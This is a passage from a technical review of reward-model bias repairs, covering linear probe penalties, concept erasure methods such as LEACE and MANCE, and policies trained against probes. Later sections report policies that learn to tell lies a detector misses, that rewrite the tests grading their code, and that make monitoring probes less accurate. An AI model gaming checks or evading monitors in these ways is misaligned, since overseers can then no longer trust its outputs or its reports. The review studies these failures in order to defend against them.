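| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | BiasReducer-M | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Training with the original reward made Qwen3-4B's responses 57 words longer and barely improved their quality. The edited reward added 11 words and improved quality by about 0.3 points. Llama's quality improved equally under both rewards, but with the edited reward its responses became slightly shorter than before training.

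These results are unlikely to be due to a smaller reward weakening optimization, because GRPO largely cancels changes in reward scale. Training on the edited reward also improved quality at least as much as training on the original did, so the policies had not stayed close to where they started.

This is good evidence that an edited head can keep working while a policy trains against it, but the experiment is small. It covers one reward model, and Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. With 100 prompts, the drop in Qwen3-4B's sycophantic responses from 8% to 4% could easily be chance. The reductions in verbosity, about 15 points for both policies, are less likely to be. The judge also checked for unsupported confidence, but the paper gives no results for it, so optimization pressure could have shifted from length to confidence without being noticed.

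### Forecasting a policy's response

Eighty rounds of training may be too few to show an edit's later effects. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well an edit's first effects predict the later ones. They retrained copies of a reward model to give more or fewer points for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They then did 54 training runs of 200 steps each from six starting policies.

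Their forecast needs only sample responses from the current policy and scores from both reward models. If Δr is the new reward minus the old one, the change in a feature f is proportional to

the average over prompts of Cov(f, Δr),

where the covariance is among responses to the same prompt. This predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast had a consistent sign, and it explained 82% of the response in headers, list markers and length. With GRPO, a version adjusted for the algorithm's rescaling predicted all 22 such directions and explained 75%.

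Wang and colleagues also tried a forecast based on the points given for each listed feature, which corresponds to the Gaussian formula Σk/β. It explained only 50%, mainly because length was not one of the listed features. After 200 steps, the policies had moved only about a quarter of the distance that the 1/β formula implies, so the formula is better read as an eventual endpoint than as a prediction for a short run.

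Wang and colleagues did not test probes or head edits, but their forecast should apply to both. A penalty or an erasure along p changes the reward by −λ(p·h), so the forecast change in any feature f is proportional to −λ·Cov(f, p·h). Two repairs along the same p with positive λ should therefore initially move any given feature in the same direction and, apart from GRPO's rescaling, differ only in how strongly they move it.

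The forecast also exposes a gap in BiasReducer's guarantee. BiasReducer computes C from responses pooled across prompts, but a policy responds to the covariance within each prompt, so a reward with no overall correlation with length could still favour longer answers to the same question. Length calibration had a similar problem in the best-of-64 test.

Quality was harder to forecast than individual features. Wang and colleagues measured how far the trained reward exceeded the reward from two stronger models, a gap that grows with reward hacking. Their predicted ranking of six edits by this gap was nearly correct between steps 20 and 30 (rank correlation 0.94) but had reversed by steps 160 to 200 (−0.77). It also reversed under GRPO.

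The policies changed most after edits that reduced the reward for headers, and by step 200 headers had fallen two to three times as much as forecast. Two of these edits also raised the reward for summaries, and they caused 30% and 48% of responses to reach the length limit. These results are a concern for bias repairs, which usually reduce the reward for something the policy already produces often.

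When Wang and colleagues replaced the reward model with any of three better ones, the early ranking held to the end instead of reversing. In a later test, policies again moved further after a reduction than after an increase, but their quality did not fall as they moved further. BiasReducer's results could therefore hold in longer training, but the 80-round runs are too short to establish that.

### The nearest test of both repairs

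No published experiment appears to compare a linear-probe penalty with a projection on the same reward model during policy training. BiasReducer's GRPO runs did not include a penalty for comparison, and Papadatos and Freedman did not test erasure.

Some related work removes the unwanted attribute while training the reward model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trains the reward model to reduce the correlation between its hidden states and a bias, then fine-tunes policies. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model whose average score on maths problems barely changed with answer length (standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups). These methods require retraining, so they don't show how two edits to a finished reward model compare.

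*IR³* comes closest. It starts with a policy that has already learned to hack its reward and trains a 98-million-parameter network to distinguish that policy's responses from those of its predecessor. It treats the network's score as a reconstruction of the reward that produced the hacking. A sparse autoencoder then splits the network's last hidden state into features. Because the head is linear, each feature adds a separate amount to the score.

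A feature counts as a hacking feature if it adds to the reward on known hacked responses and its contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. R_hack is the sum of the hacking features' contributions, and R_clean is the rest of the reward. Training on R_clean alone is erasure with α = 1, and training on R_clean − η·R_hack is equivalent to α = 1 + η. The paper gives η = 1 for a related method that does not use reinforcement learning. The same value here would mean α = 2.

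Both methods used PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm from which GRPO derives. The table compares them with ordinary PPO on the unrepaired reward.

| Measure | Unrepaired | Erasure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward in a synthetic test | 3.52 | 4.21 | 4.38 |
| Gap between trained and true reward | 1.86 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Responses both longer and worse than alternatives | 42% | 21% | 16% |
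| Win rate at equal length | 50.0% | 63.5% | 67.2% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 23.4% | 10.8% | 8.2% |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 89.8% | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The penalty did better than erasure on every measure, but erasure achieved most of the same improvement. The table has no error bars, so the smaller differences between the two methods may not be reliable.

The starting point also favoured the penalty. *IR³* corrects a policy that already hacks, and its KL term holds the new policy close to the hacked one. Suppose the hacked policy has the ideal form π₀·exp((R_clean + R_hack)/β), where π₀ is its predecessor. If erasure then trains it to the optimum with the same β, the result is proportional to

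π₀ · exp((2R_clean + R_hack)/β).

Erasure removes the reward for hacking, but the policy keeps the full effect that reward had during earlier training. A penalty with η = 1 cancels that effect, giving π₀·exp(2R_clean/β). If both methods had started from π₀, there would have been no such effect for erasure to undo.

The formula is only a rough guide, since erasure still cut refusals of harmless requests by more than half. Strengthening the clean part of the reward must have moved the policy somewhat away from hacking. Even so, the penalty's advantage in *IR³* may apply mainly to repairing a policy that already hacks. The result is weaker evidence about whether to penalize or erase when training a policy from the start. The test also used groups of autoencoder features on a reconstructed reward, so the result may not carry over to a single probe direction in an ordinary reward model.

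## What linear erasure leaves behind

Projection removes one or a few directions from a hidden state with thousands of dimensions. The remaining dimensions may still carry information about the concept, individually or in combination. This matters more when the hidden state feeds into another layer of the network than when it feeds into a linear head, which can use much less of that information.

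### The guarantee

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when a concept becomes unreadable to linear classifiers. They proved that the following conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor beats the best constant guess under any convex loss, a family that includes the usual losses for logistic and least-squares regression.
- The average hidden state is the same for examples with the concept and examples without it.
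- Every coordinate of the hidden state has zero covariance with the concept label.

The proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's average output on a group depends only on the group's average hidden state. By Jensen's inequality, replacing all the outputs in a group with their average cannot increase a convex loss. If the two groups have the same average hidden state, this makes the predictor constant, so no linear predictor can do better than a constant. If the averages differ, a small weight along the difference lowers the logistic loss.

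Fully erasing the difference of means therefore gives the guarantee for the examples used to compute it. Erasing a trained classifier's weight vector usually doesn't, because that vector points along Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) and projecting it out removes only part of the gap between the means. For example, if the gap is (1, 1) and the variances within each group are 1 and 4, the classifier's weights are proportional to (1, 0.25), and removing that direction leaves about half of the gap.

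Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) deals with the remainder by training a classifier, projecting out the directions it uses, and repeating until new classifiers perform at chance. Fein and colleagues used it to check how separable the biases they studied were. INLP can remove far more than the concept. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove part-of-speech information, in 18 categories, from a layer of the language model BERT. Twenty rounds deleted 360 of the layer's 768 dimensions, while their own method deleted 17. Even after INLP, a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common category.

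The number of rounds doesn't reliably measure how many directions a concept occupies, either. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) points out that an invertible change of coordinates preserves every linear score but changes the angles between directions. The same concept can therefore take one round to erase in one set of coordinates and two in another.

### The smallest sufficient edit

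Many linear edits make the averages coincide. Setting every hidden state to zero would do it. LEACE is the edit that changes the hidden states least:

h_new = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the average hidden state, W is the whitening matrix Σ^(−1/2), and W⁺ reverses the whitening. P projects onto the directions that correlate with the concept after whitening.

LEACE whitens the data because ordinary distance treats one unit of change the same in every direction, though one unit can be a large change for a coordinate that hardly varies and a small one for a coordinate that varies widely. Whitening rescales changes relative to the normal variation of the data. LEACE projects at right angles in the whitened units and then converts back. Belrose and colleagues proved that the result is the smallest sufficient edit under every distance that comes from an inner product, including both whitened and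 ordinary distance.

For a single concept, let σ be the covariance between the hidden state and the concept label. The formula becomes

h_new = h − σ · [σᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ).

LEACE thus measures the concept along Σ⁻¹σ, the direction of the best linear probe, and subtracts along σ, which for a yes-or-no concept points along the difference between the class means. Plain projection uses p for both. With a linear head, applying LEACE to the last hidden state is still a probe penalty, and its size depends on w·σ.

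In the earlier example, where quality and flattery each had variance 1 and their correlation was 0.5, LEACE changes the hidden state by 1.25 squared units on average. Deleting the direction (0.5, 1) by plain projection also removes all covariance with flattery, but it changes the state more, by 1.4. Deleting only the flattery coordinate changes the state by only 1.0, but the remaining quality coordinate still predicts flattery.

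### New data and subgroups

The guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the eraser. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), new linear probes still reached balanced accuracies of 66.3% and 73.0% on held-out data after single-direction LEACE edits, where chance is 50%. They reached 89.3% and 92.7% when a random direction was removed instead.

Sampling error can cause such a shortfall. A hypothetical case has 1,000 uncorrelated dimensions, each with a variance of 1 within each group, and true group averages 3 units apart. With 200 examples per group, the error in the estimated gap has a length of about 3.2, slightly more than the gap itself. Projecting out the estimated direction removes the gap exactly in the fitting data but leaves about 2.2 of its 3 units in new data. The accuracy of the best possible linear classifier would fall only from 93% to 86%. Real hidden states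 have correlated dimensions, and matched pairs cancel much of the noise, so the error may be smaller in practice. But *HARVE* estimated each flaw direction from about nine pairs.

The guarantee also applies to the data as a whole, not to each group within it. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and measured how well a linear classifier identified each person's profession. Its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between its accuracy for women and for men in the same profession fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points. When they refitted the classifier to the erased representations, the gap rose to 15.8 points, undoing about two thirds of the improvement.

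After linear erasure, a linear classifier can still treat women and men differently within a profession, because only their overall averages coincide. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) tested for this by fitting a separate concept probe within each task class, and found that low linear leakage overall does not imply low leakage within the classes. Best-of-N and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so the subgroup that matters for a reward model is the set of answers to one prompt.

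### Four points

A concept can remain fully readable when every linear probe fails. For example, a model might have four equally common hidden states. Two, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have the concept, and the other two, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), do not. Both pairs average to (0, 0), so LEACE has nothing to remove, and a logistic probe would assign every state a probability of 50%. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 whenever the concept is present and −1 whenever it is absent.

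(Someone could still draw a line that classifies three of the four points correctly. The guarantee concerns convex losses, not accuracy, although no linear score ranks the two groups better than chance here.)

Sycophancy can have this structure. Let the first coordinate be 1 if a comment praises a poem and −1 if it criticizes the poem, and let the second be 1 if the user likes the poem and −1 if they dislike it. The product is then 1 if the comment agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees. Neither coordinate alone reveals agreement, and both are useful for a reward model to represent.

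An ordinary network layer can compute agreement from these coordinates. The ReLU function, common in neural networks, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Adding two ReLU units gives

ReLU(h₁ + h₂) + ReLU(−h₁ − h₂) = |h₁ + h₂|,

which is 2 for both points with the concept and 0 for the other two. A linear probe on the next layer would therefore read the concept perfectly.

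### Concepts that came back

Researchers noticed the problem before LEACE existed. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained text classifiers against an adversary trained to detect the author's demographic group. The adversary's accuracy ended at chance, but a classifier trained afterwards on the same representations did substantially better. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. After debiasing, the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected gender well enough to recover it.

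Kernel methods try to erase more by mapping hidden states into a richer space of nonlinear features and erasing the concept linearly there. Belrose and colleagues cite work from 2022 which found that an eraser fitted with one kernel did not generalize well to others. They conjecture that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

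In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied AION-1, a network that processes images and brightness measurements of galaxies. They used LEACE to erase a galaxy's spatial extent from the output of the first of 12 blocks. The share of variance in spatial extent that a linear probe could explain (R²) fell from 0.903 to 0. Immediately after the next block's attention step, it was back up to 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited network.

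Zhang and colleagues fitted the eraser to the average over each galaxy's 585 tokens, so the guarantee holds only for that average. Individual tokens could still carry the information, and attention mixes tokens with weights that depend on their content. That may be how spatial extent returned to the average, but the experiment doesn't establish whether the network recomputed the same representation or formed a different one. The edit still affected the end of the network, where the score of a probe for redshift, which the network uses spatial extent to predict, fell from 0.918 to 0.865. A control edit fitted to shuffled labels reduced it only to 0.908.

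Fel and colleagues observed the four-point pattern in DINOv2, a vision network. They trained it to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds on images in which the background always matched the bird, so the network could do well using only the background. When they applied LEACE at the ninth block during training, a new linear probe for the background scored an AUC of 0.59 there, not far above chance. A nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and linear probe performance recovered within two layers. The average states for land and water backgrounds coincided, but the states varied along different directions in the two groups, as the two pairs of points do.

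Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied a much smaller network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and reconstructs them. They trained it to stop reconstructing one feature, then trained it further on the other 15 outputs. A linear probe's AUC for the suppressed feature fell to 0.51, but an ensemble of decision trees still reached 0.72, down from 0.93 before suppression. The remaining signal was weak, since adding noise a tenth of the hidden state's original size reduced the ensemble to chance. The experiment suppressed the feature by training rather than with an eraser, so it shows only that a failed linear probe is poor evidence of deletion.

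Samanta and colleagues fit LEACE in a separate comparison, where it damaged a neighbouring feature. Two features shared an axis in opposite directions, and erasing one of them raised the error in reconstructing the other from 0.020 to 0.044. In general, if two directions have a cosine of ρ, a linear edit that deletes one and preserves the other must stretch some hidden states by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This factor is 1.09 at a cosine of 0.4, the average between flaws and style in *HARVE*, and 2.3 at 0.9, while at a cosine of 1 no such edit exists.

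### Refitting the eraser during training

An eraser fitted once goes out of date if the network keeps training after the edit. Fel and colleagues studied this by penalizing the bird classifier for relying on a background direction. When they held the direction fixed, the network encoded the background along a new direction that the penalty did not cover. When they recomputed the direction every 50 steps, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from about 85% to 95%. In their linear model, the new encoding grows in proportion to how much the concept would still help reduce the training loss.

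Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, refitted LEACE every five epochs while training a network that compresses images for transmission. On photographs of faces, the network had to preserve whether a person was smiling and hide the person's gender. It identified smiles with 86.3% accuracy, compared with 60.7% when LEACE was added after training. Adding LEACE after training hid gender slightly better from linear probes, which identified it with 50.2% accuracy instead of 53.8%.

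However, the privacy may not come from the refitted eraser. When Eid and colleagues turned off every privacy term in training, including LEACE, a nonlinear attacker still identified gender only 55.3% of the time, the same as with the full system. An attacker who knew only whether the person was smiling could have reached 58.0%. Their results support refitting as a way to preserve accuracy while erasing, but they are a weak test of whether refitting stops leaks.

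According to Fel and colleagues' theoretical analysis, repeatedly refitting a linear eraser during training can even strengthen nonlinear encoding of a concept. The outputs of ReLU layers already carry some information about the concept in how they vary together. Training strengthens this signal because each refit blocks every linear way to use the concept but leaves the nonlinear one open. The outcome also depended on which layer they erased from. After erasure during training at DINOv2's last layer, even nonlinear probes could not recover the background.

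### Nonlinear erasers and their cost

The next step up from LEACE is to remove differences in how the two groups vary as well as in their averages. In the four-point example, the concept's points vary along (1, 1) and the others vary along (1, −1). Removing only one direction is not enough, because the absolute value of the coordinate along the other still identifies the concept. Removing both deletes the entire two-dimensional state. In a space with thousands of dimensions, losing two does little harm unless they also carry something useful.

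MANCE++, the full method in *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026), first applies LEACE and then removes the two directions along which the groups' covariances differ most. Next, it trains a nonlinear probe and moves each hidden state to make the probe less certain. To avoid damaging other information, it moves a state only along directions in which nearby natural states vary, and by no more than a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours. It repeats these moves for 60 rounds, retraining the probe every eight.

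They tested several erasers on 13 language models and the concepts of sycophancy, gender and response safety. The table shows how much more accurate a nonlinear probe trained after each edit was than always guessing the majority class. Each edit could lower accuracy on a related concept by at most three percentage points. The times are for fitting and applying each method once to erase gender from a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

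| Method | Nonlinear probe above majority guess (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 4 seconds |
| LEACE and covariance step | 8.9 | a few seconds |
| INLP | 13.8 | 287 seconds |
| IGBP (moves states toward a nonlinear probe's boundary) | 9.4 | 20–24 seconds |
| Obliviator (erases in a space of nonlinear features) | 4.0 | 20–24 seconds |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 475 seconds |

These averages combine very different results for different concepts. For sycophancy, linear erasure already reduced the nonlinear probe's accuracy to about chance, so the residue LEACE left for gender and safety must have averaged around 28 points. This is encouraging for a repair aimed at sycophancy, but Avitan and colleagues used only one sycophancy dataset and tested the middle layers of ordinary language models, not reward models.

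A score of zero also depends on the probe. The paper used a small, briefly trained network with 128 hidden units, and it describes the result as a measurement under a fixed protocol, not a guarantee. The comparison with Obliviator is hard to interpret because the paper gives conflicting counts of the settings in which Obliviator stayed within the accuracy limit.

Other methods give up dimensions to achieve nonlinear erasure. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns a projection that matches the distributions of hidden states with and without the concept, and the user chooses how many dimensions to keep. Recovering the concept becomes steadily harder as that number falls. Obliviator can return a vector with a different number of dimensions from the original, which an existing reward head could not take as input.

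For a reward model, the eight minutes of fitting matter less than the work on each new answer, because MANCE has to find the answer's nearest neighbours among stored hidden states before it can edit the answer. It is also less accurate where natural examples are sparse, as they are likely to be for unusual answers that a policy starts producing during training. Because the edit varies from answer to answer, its effect on the score no longer equals a probe penalty with a single λ.

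### What a reward model can still use

None of these recovery experiments used a reward model, so their implications for one have to be inferred. Erasure is safest when it edits the last hidden state of a frozen network with a linear head. The head computes only w·h, so it cannot multiply coordinates or take absolute values. If a reward model favours agreement both with users who like a poem and with users who dislike it, its earlier layers must already have combined tone and opinion into a feature the head can read linearly. Erasing that feature prevents the head from using it, even if a nonlinear probe could reconstruct agreement from what is left.

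LEACE equalizes only the mean scores of flattering and plain answers, so selection can still favor one kind, because it depends on the highest scores. Suppose that after erasure both kinds average 0, but flattering answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 and plain ones 1.0. With normally distributed scores and 32 answers of each kind, best-of-64 would return a flattering answer about 89% of the time. At β = 0.5, Shapira and colleagues' formula for λ would give a further penalty of 1.25 points.

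This could happen if flattering answers vary more in some other feature that the head rewards. A developer can check for it by comparing the full distributions of edited scores for flattering and plain answers to the same prompts. The check doesn't need a nonlinear probe, because the policy learns from the reward model only through a single number, the score.

An edit at an earlier layer is riskier. Erasing agreement in the middle of the network leaves tone and opinion in place, and later layers can combine them again, as the network in the astronomy experiment may have done with spatial extent. To counter this, Belrose and colleagues propose concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn. But scrubbing part-of-speech information from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no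 effect. Part of speech is central to predicting text, so scrubbing a narrower concept might do less damage.

Retraining the reward model can also bring the concept back. If annotators' choices still favour flattery, detecting it still lowers the training loss, and the earlier layers can encode it along a direction that the old eraser does not cover. Even refitting only the head could restore part of the bias, as refitting the profession classifier did. Correcting the preference data as well would reduce the training pressure to relearn the concept.

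The remaining risk is that the policy flatters in ways the fitting examples don't cover. Setting the head's weight along p to zero stops p from affecting the score on any answer, but the claim that flattery has no other route into the score applies only to the fitting examples. If those examples flatter with opening compliments, p may miss a policy that flatters by calling the user's reasoning unusually perceptive.

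A change in the mix of prompts can have the same effect. In the poem example, the head might add one point for praise and subtract one for criticism. If half of the users like their poems, agreeing and disagreeing comments have the same average score, so a linear test finds no bias toward agreement. If that share rises to 90%, agreeing comments average 0.8 and disagreeing ones −0.8, although neither the network nor the head has changed.

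The published checks on edited reward models leave much of this unresolved. Fein and colleagues' separability check used only linear classifiers. *HARVE* and *BiasReducer* edit only the head, so a probe on the hidden state would detect the concept as well as before and would not show whether the reward still depends on it. A more informative test would repeat the comparison of edited scores on answers collected at several points during policy training, because the examples used to fit the edit cannot represent answers the policy has not yet produced.

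## Policies trained against a probe

A probe penalty rewards a policy for answers that the probe scores low. When the scores fall during training, the policy may have dropped the unwanted behaviour, or it may still show the behaviour in a form that the probe scores lower. Experiments have produced both outcomes. The outcome depends largely on which network the probe reads and on whether the policy has an easy way to earn reward without the behaviour.

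### Frozen and live readers

In a frozen set-up, the probe reads a network that doesn't change while the policy trains. That network can be a finished reward model, as in Papadatos and Freedman's sycophancy penalty, or a copy of the policy from before training. The probe's score depends only on the text, so the policy can lower it only by writing something different.

In a live set-up, the probe reads the hidden states of the policy being trained. The reading depends on both the text and the policy's weights θ, so it can change after an update even when the answer is the same.

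Fel and colleagues express the difference as two terms in a gradient. If s_θ(y) is the reading of answer y, the gradient of the average reading is

average of [s_θ(y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x)] + average of [∇s_θ(y)].

The first term of the gradient changes how probable each answer is, and the second changes the probe's reading of an answer whose text stays the same. GRPO and similar algorithms treat the reading as a constant and use only the first term. A developer can also backpropagate through the probe, which adds the second term and trains the hidden states directly to give lower readings. Even without the second term, if the probe reads the current hidden states of the model being trained, its readings can change, because any update to the weights can shift those states as a side effect.

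The phrase "frozen probe" can hide this distinction. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) keeps the probe's weights fixed but applies the probe to the activations of the policy in training. The probe's score enters both the reward and a differentiable loss term, so the set-up is live and has both gradient terms.

Researchers can separate the two effects by scoring the trained policy's answers with both the original network and the trained one. If the average reading has fallen by 2 points on the original network and by 3 on the trained one, the new text accounts for 2 points of the drop and the changed representations account for the remaining point.

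### A lie detector that labels the training data

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a logistic probe on the middle layer of the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recognize lies. They kept the probe frozen and used it only to label preference pairs, each containing a truthful and a deceptive answer to a question about facts stated in the prompt. They then trained a reward model on the labels and a policy against that reward model with GRPO. For comparison, they trained other policies directly on the labels with DPO.

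The labels simulate annotators who prefer a lie to the truth unless the probe flags the lie. An undetected lie is worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators would prefer an undetected lie to a truthful answer 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time (the paper gives 5%). The best policy under this reward is to lie without being detected, so the set-up tests whether training produces that policy.

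The result depended on the probe's detection rate, the share of lies it flags. When the rate was below about 70–75%, GRPO produced policies that lied in more than 85% of their answers. A policy trained with a 95% detection rate lied in 8% of its answers. With DPO, policies lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates, and they lied gradually more often as detection got worse.

A short calculation shows how much the GRPO policies adapted to the probe. If a policy could not tell which of its lies would be flagged, lying at a detection rate of t would earn on average

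2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

That exceeds the 1 point for a truthful answer only when t is below one third. The GRPO policies turned to lying when t was about twice that, so they must have favoured lies that the probe missed. Consistent with this, almost all the answers from one deceptive policy scored below the probe's threshold. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and doesn't try out new answers, so its policies had less opportunity to find the probe's errors.

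At a detection rate of about 70%, policies with a KL penalty coefficient (β) below 0.05 gave undetected lies about 90% of the time, while lying fell toward zero as β increased. At a detection rate of about 90%, β made much less difference. A strong KL penalty kept the policy honest here because the reference model was already honest. It would protect less against flattery that the starting policy already shows.

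The probe still gave many of the deceptive policies' lies much higher readings than truthful answers, although these readings were below the threshold used in training. A lower threshold would have caught more of the lies but also raised more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave used one dataset and simulated annotators, so the exact thresholds may not apply elsewhere. They also found that a more powerful reward model generally led to more deception at the same detection rate. Presumably it learned more precisely which lies the probe missed and passed that information on to the policy.

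### Rewards from a frozen copy of the policy

*Features as Rewards* trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct or retract its own false claims, using probes on a frozen copy of the original model to score each attempt. The reward was the probe score multiplied by the original model's ratings of whether the attempt was readable and on topic.

The 58% reduction in hallucinations combines three effects. The trained policy answering unaided accounted for 10 percentage points. Inserting corrections while the policy was still writing made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for another 35, and the corrections themselves accounted for 13. The inserted corrections needed separate probes to find likely errors, so the 10-point reduction is the relevant one for a developer who wants to deploy the trained policy without probes.

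The policy's answers contained an average of 63.4 factual claims, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not achieve this by saying less. The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained policy's hidden states as on the frozen copy's, although this check used a single training run. The paper concludes that learning to correct errors was easier than learning to fool the probe, and warns that further optimization could change that. Gemini 2.5 Pro provided the probes' labels and graded the final policy, so some errors common to the labels and the grades could have gone unnoticed despite the researchers' manual checks.

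Fel and colleagues compared frozen and live readers more directly. They trained two chat models to avoid harmful answers. The whole reward was a harmfulness score from layer 19, with a KL term to limit drift. One of the three methods backpropagated through a live probe. The other two used a difference-of-means direction without backpropagation, one on the live policy and the other on a frozen copy. The table shows results for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Harmfulness runs from 0 to 1, and the last column gives the AUC of a probe fitted before training.

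| Training signal | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | AUC of original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Live probe, with backpropagation | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Live direction, no backpropagation | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Frozen copy, no backpropagation | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |

The behaviour fell in all three cases according to the separate harmfulness judge, but backpropagation also made the probe less accurate. In a longer run with backpropagation, the original probe's AUC fell to 0.30, meaning it ranked harmful answers below safe ones more often than not. A newly fitted linear probe still reached an AUC of at least 0.83, so the hidden states still encoded harmfulness.

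The methods differ in more than backpropagation, so Fel and colleagues ran a control. They started with training on a frozen copy and added a loss term that passed through a fixed probe on the live policy. On Mistral, the added term cut the original probe's AUC from 0.82 to 0.67. On a version of Llama-3-8B with its refusals removed, the AUC started at 0.84 and ended at 0.74. This is good evidence that the direct gradient causes most of the damage, although they ran each setting only once.

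Freezing the reader didn't stop the policy from over-optimizing the text. The policy answered 80% of safe prompts, the lowest rate that the rule for choosing checkpoints allowed. In longer runs, the answers became moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which are harmless but useless. A sycophancy penalty on a frozen reward model carries the same risk.

In a small course project at Stanford, training against a probe lowered its reading without a matching change in behaviour. The project trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The reward subtracted a language model's rating of how much the response deferred to the user. It also subtracted a probe reading, taken on the frozen original model, along a persona vector, which is a difference-of-means direction for sycophancy. The reading fell by about 0.9 standard deviations, while rated deference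 changed by only 1.7 points out of 100, which could be chance. The result comes from one run of one model, and the reading had far more influence on the reward than the deference rating did.

### Probes on the policy itself

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used a live reader without backpropagating through it. They trained two small language models with GRPO on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests that graded their code. A program that passed all the tests earned 3.5 points, whether or not the model had tampered with them, and one that ran but failed earned 0.5.

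To detect tampering, they computed a difference-of-means direction for "shortcuts" from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. They projected the policy's hidden states for each answer onto this direction and standardized the result within the group to get a score z. (The paper describes reading the last token of the prompt, but that would give every answer in a group the same score, so it presumably means the last token of the answer.) They then tried two penalties on answers with above-average scores:

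- subtraction: r' = r − α·z
- discounting: r' = r·(1 − α·σ(z))

GRPO computed its advantages from the adjusted rewards, and both penalties used α = 2. The table gives the percentage of answers that tampered with the tests when the models still had permission, and the percentage of problems the models solved when they didn't have it.

| Method | Phi-4-mini: tampering | Solved | Llama-3.2-3B: tampering | Solved |
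|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Projection in the policy | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Subtraction | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Discounting | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |

Discounting worked best. It reduced tampering from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B. The drop was real, because Wu and Tang could identify rewritten tests without using the probe. Discounting also recovered most of the lost ability, judging by the 15.2% and 6.8% of problems the models solved when permission was never granted.

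Wu and Tang attribute the advantage of discounting to its focus on high-reward answers. Another reason may be that discounting can make a successful hack's reward lower than an honest failure's. At z = 1, subtraction lowers the hack's reward from 3.5 to 1.5, which is still above the 0.5 for an honest failure, while discounting with α = 2 lowers it to −1.6. The multiplier at this setting is negative for every above-average score, so it makes a positive reward negative. With α = 1, the multiplier stays positive and a hack at z = 1 still gets 0.9. This fits the result for Phi-4-mini, whose tampering fell from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2.

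The projection row should not count against erasure in reward models. Wu and Tang removed the shortcut direction from the policy's hidden states during generation but left the full reward for tampering in place, so training could still favour tampering by other routes. Erasing a concept from a reward model, by contrast, removes some of the reward for it.

Wu and Tang checked whether the shortcut direction stayed stable during training and found that its cosine similarity with the original direction was at least 0.99. They checked only models trained without the penalty, so the result doesn't show whether the penalty moved the representation.

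*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports a less encouraging result on a similar programming task, also with a live reader and no backpropagation. Most of the ten runs with a simple probe penalty still ended in reward hacking. The policy's text had made the probe less accurate before hacking became dominant, and the policy's representations shifted afterwards.

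The probe's initial accuracy did not predict these results well. Simulated monitors that made random errors and were right only 70% or 90% of the time did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate. A real probe tends to make the same error on similar answers, which a policy can learn to exploit in a way it can't with random errors. The lie detector showed the same pattern.

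A stronger penalty reduced hacking but increased the shift in the representations. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's reading and had twice the weight of the reward for correct code, 40% of runs ended up producing mostly incorrect answers. Dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them prevented the shift, but the policy still learned to hack in some runs.

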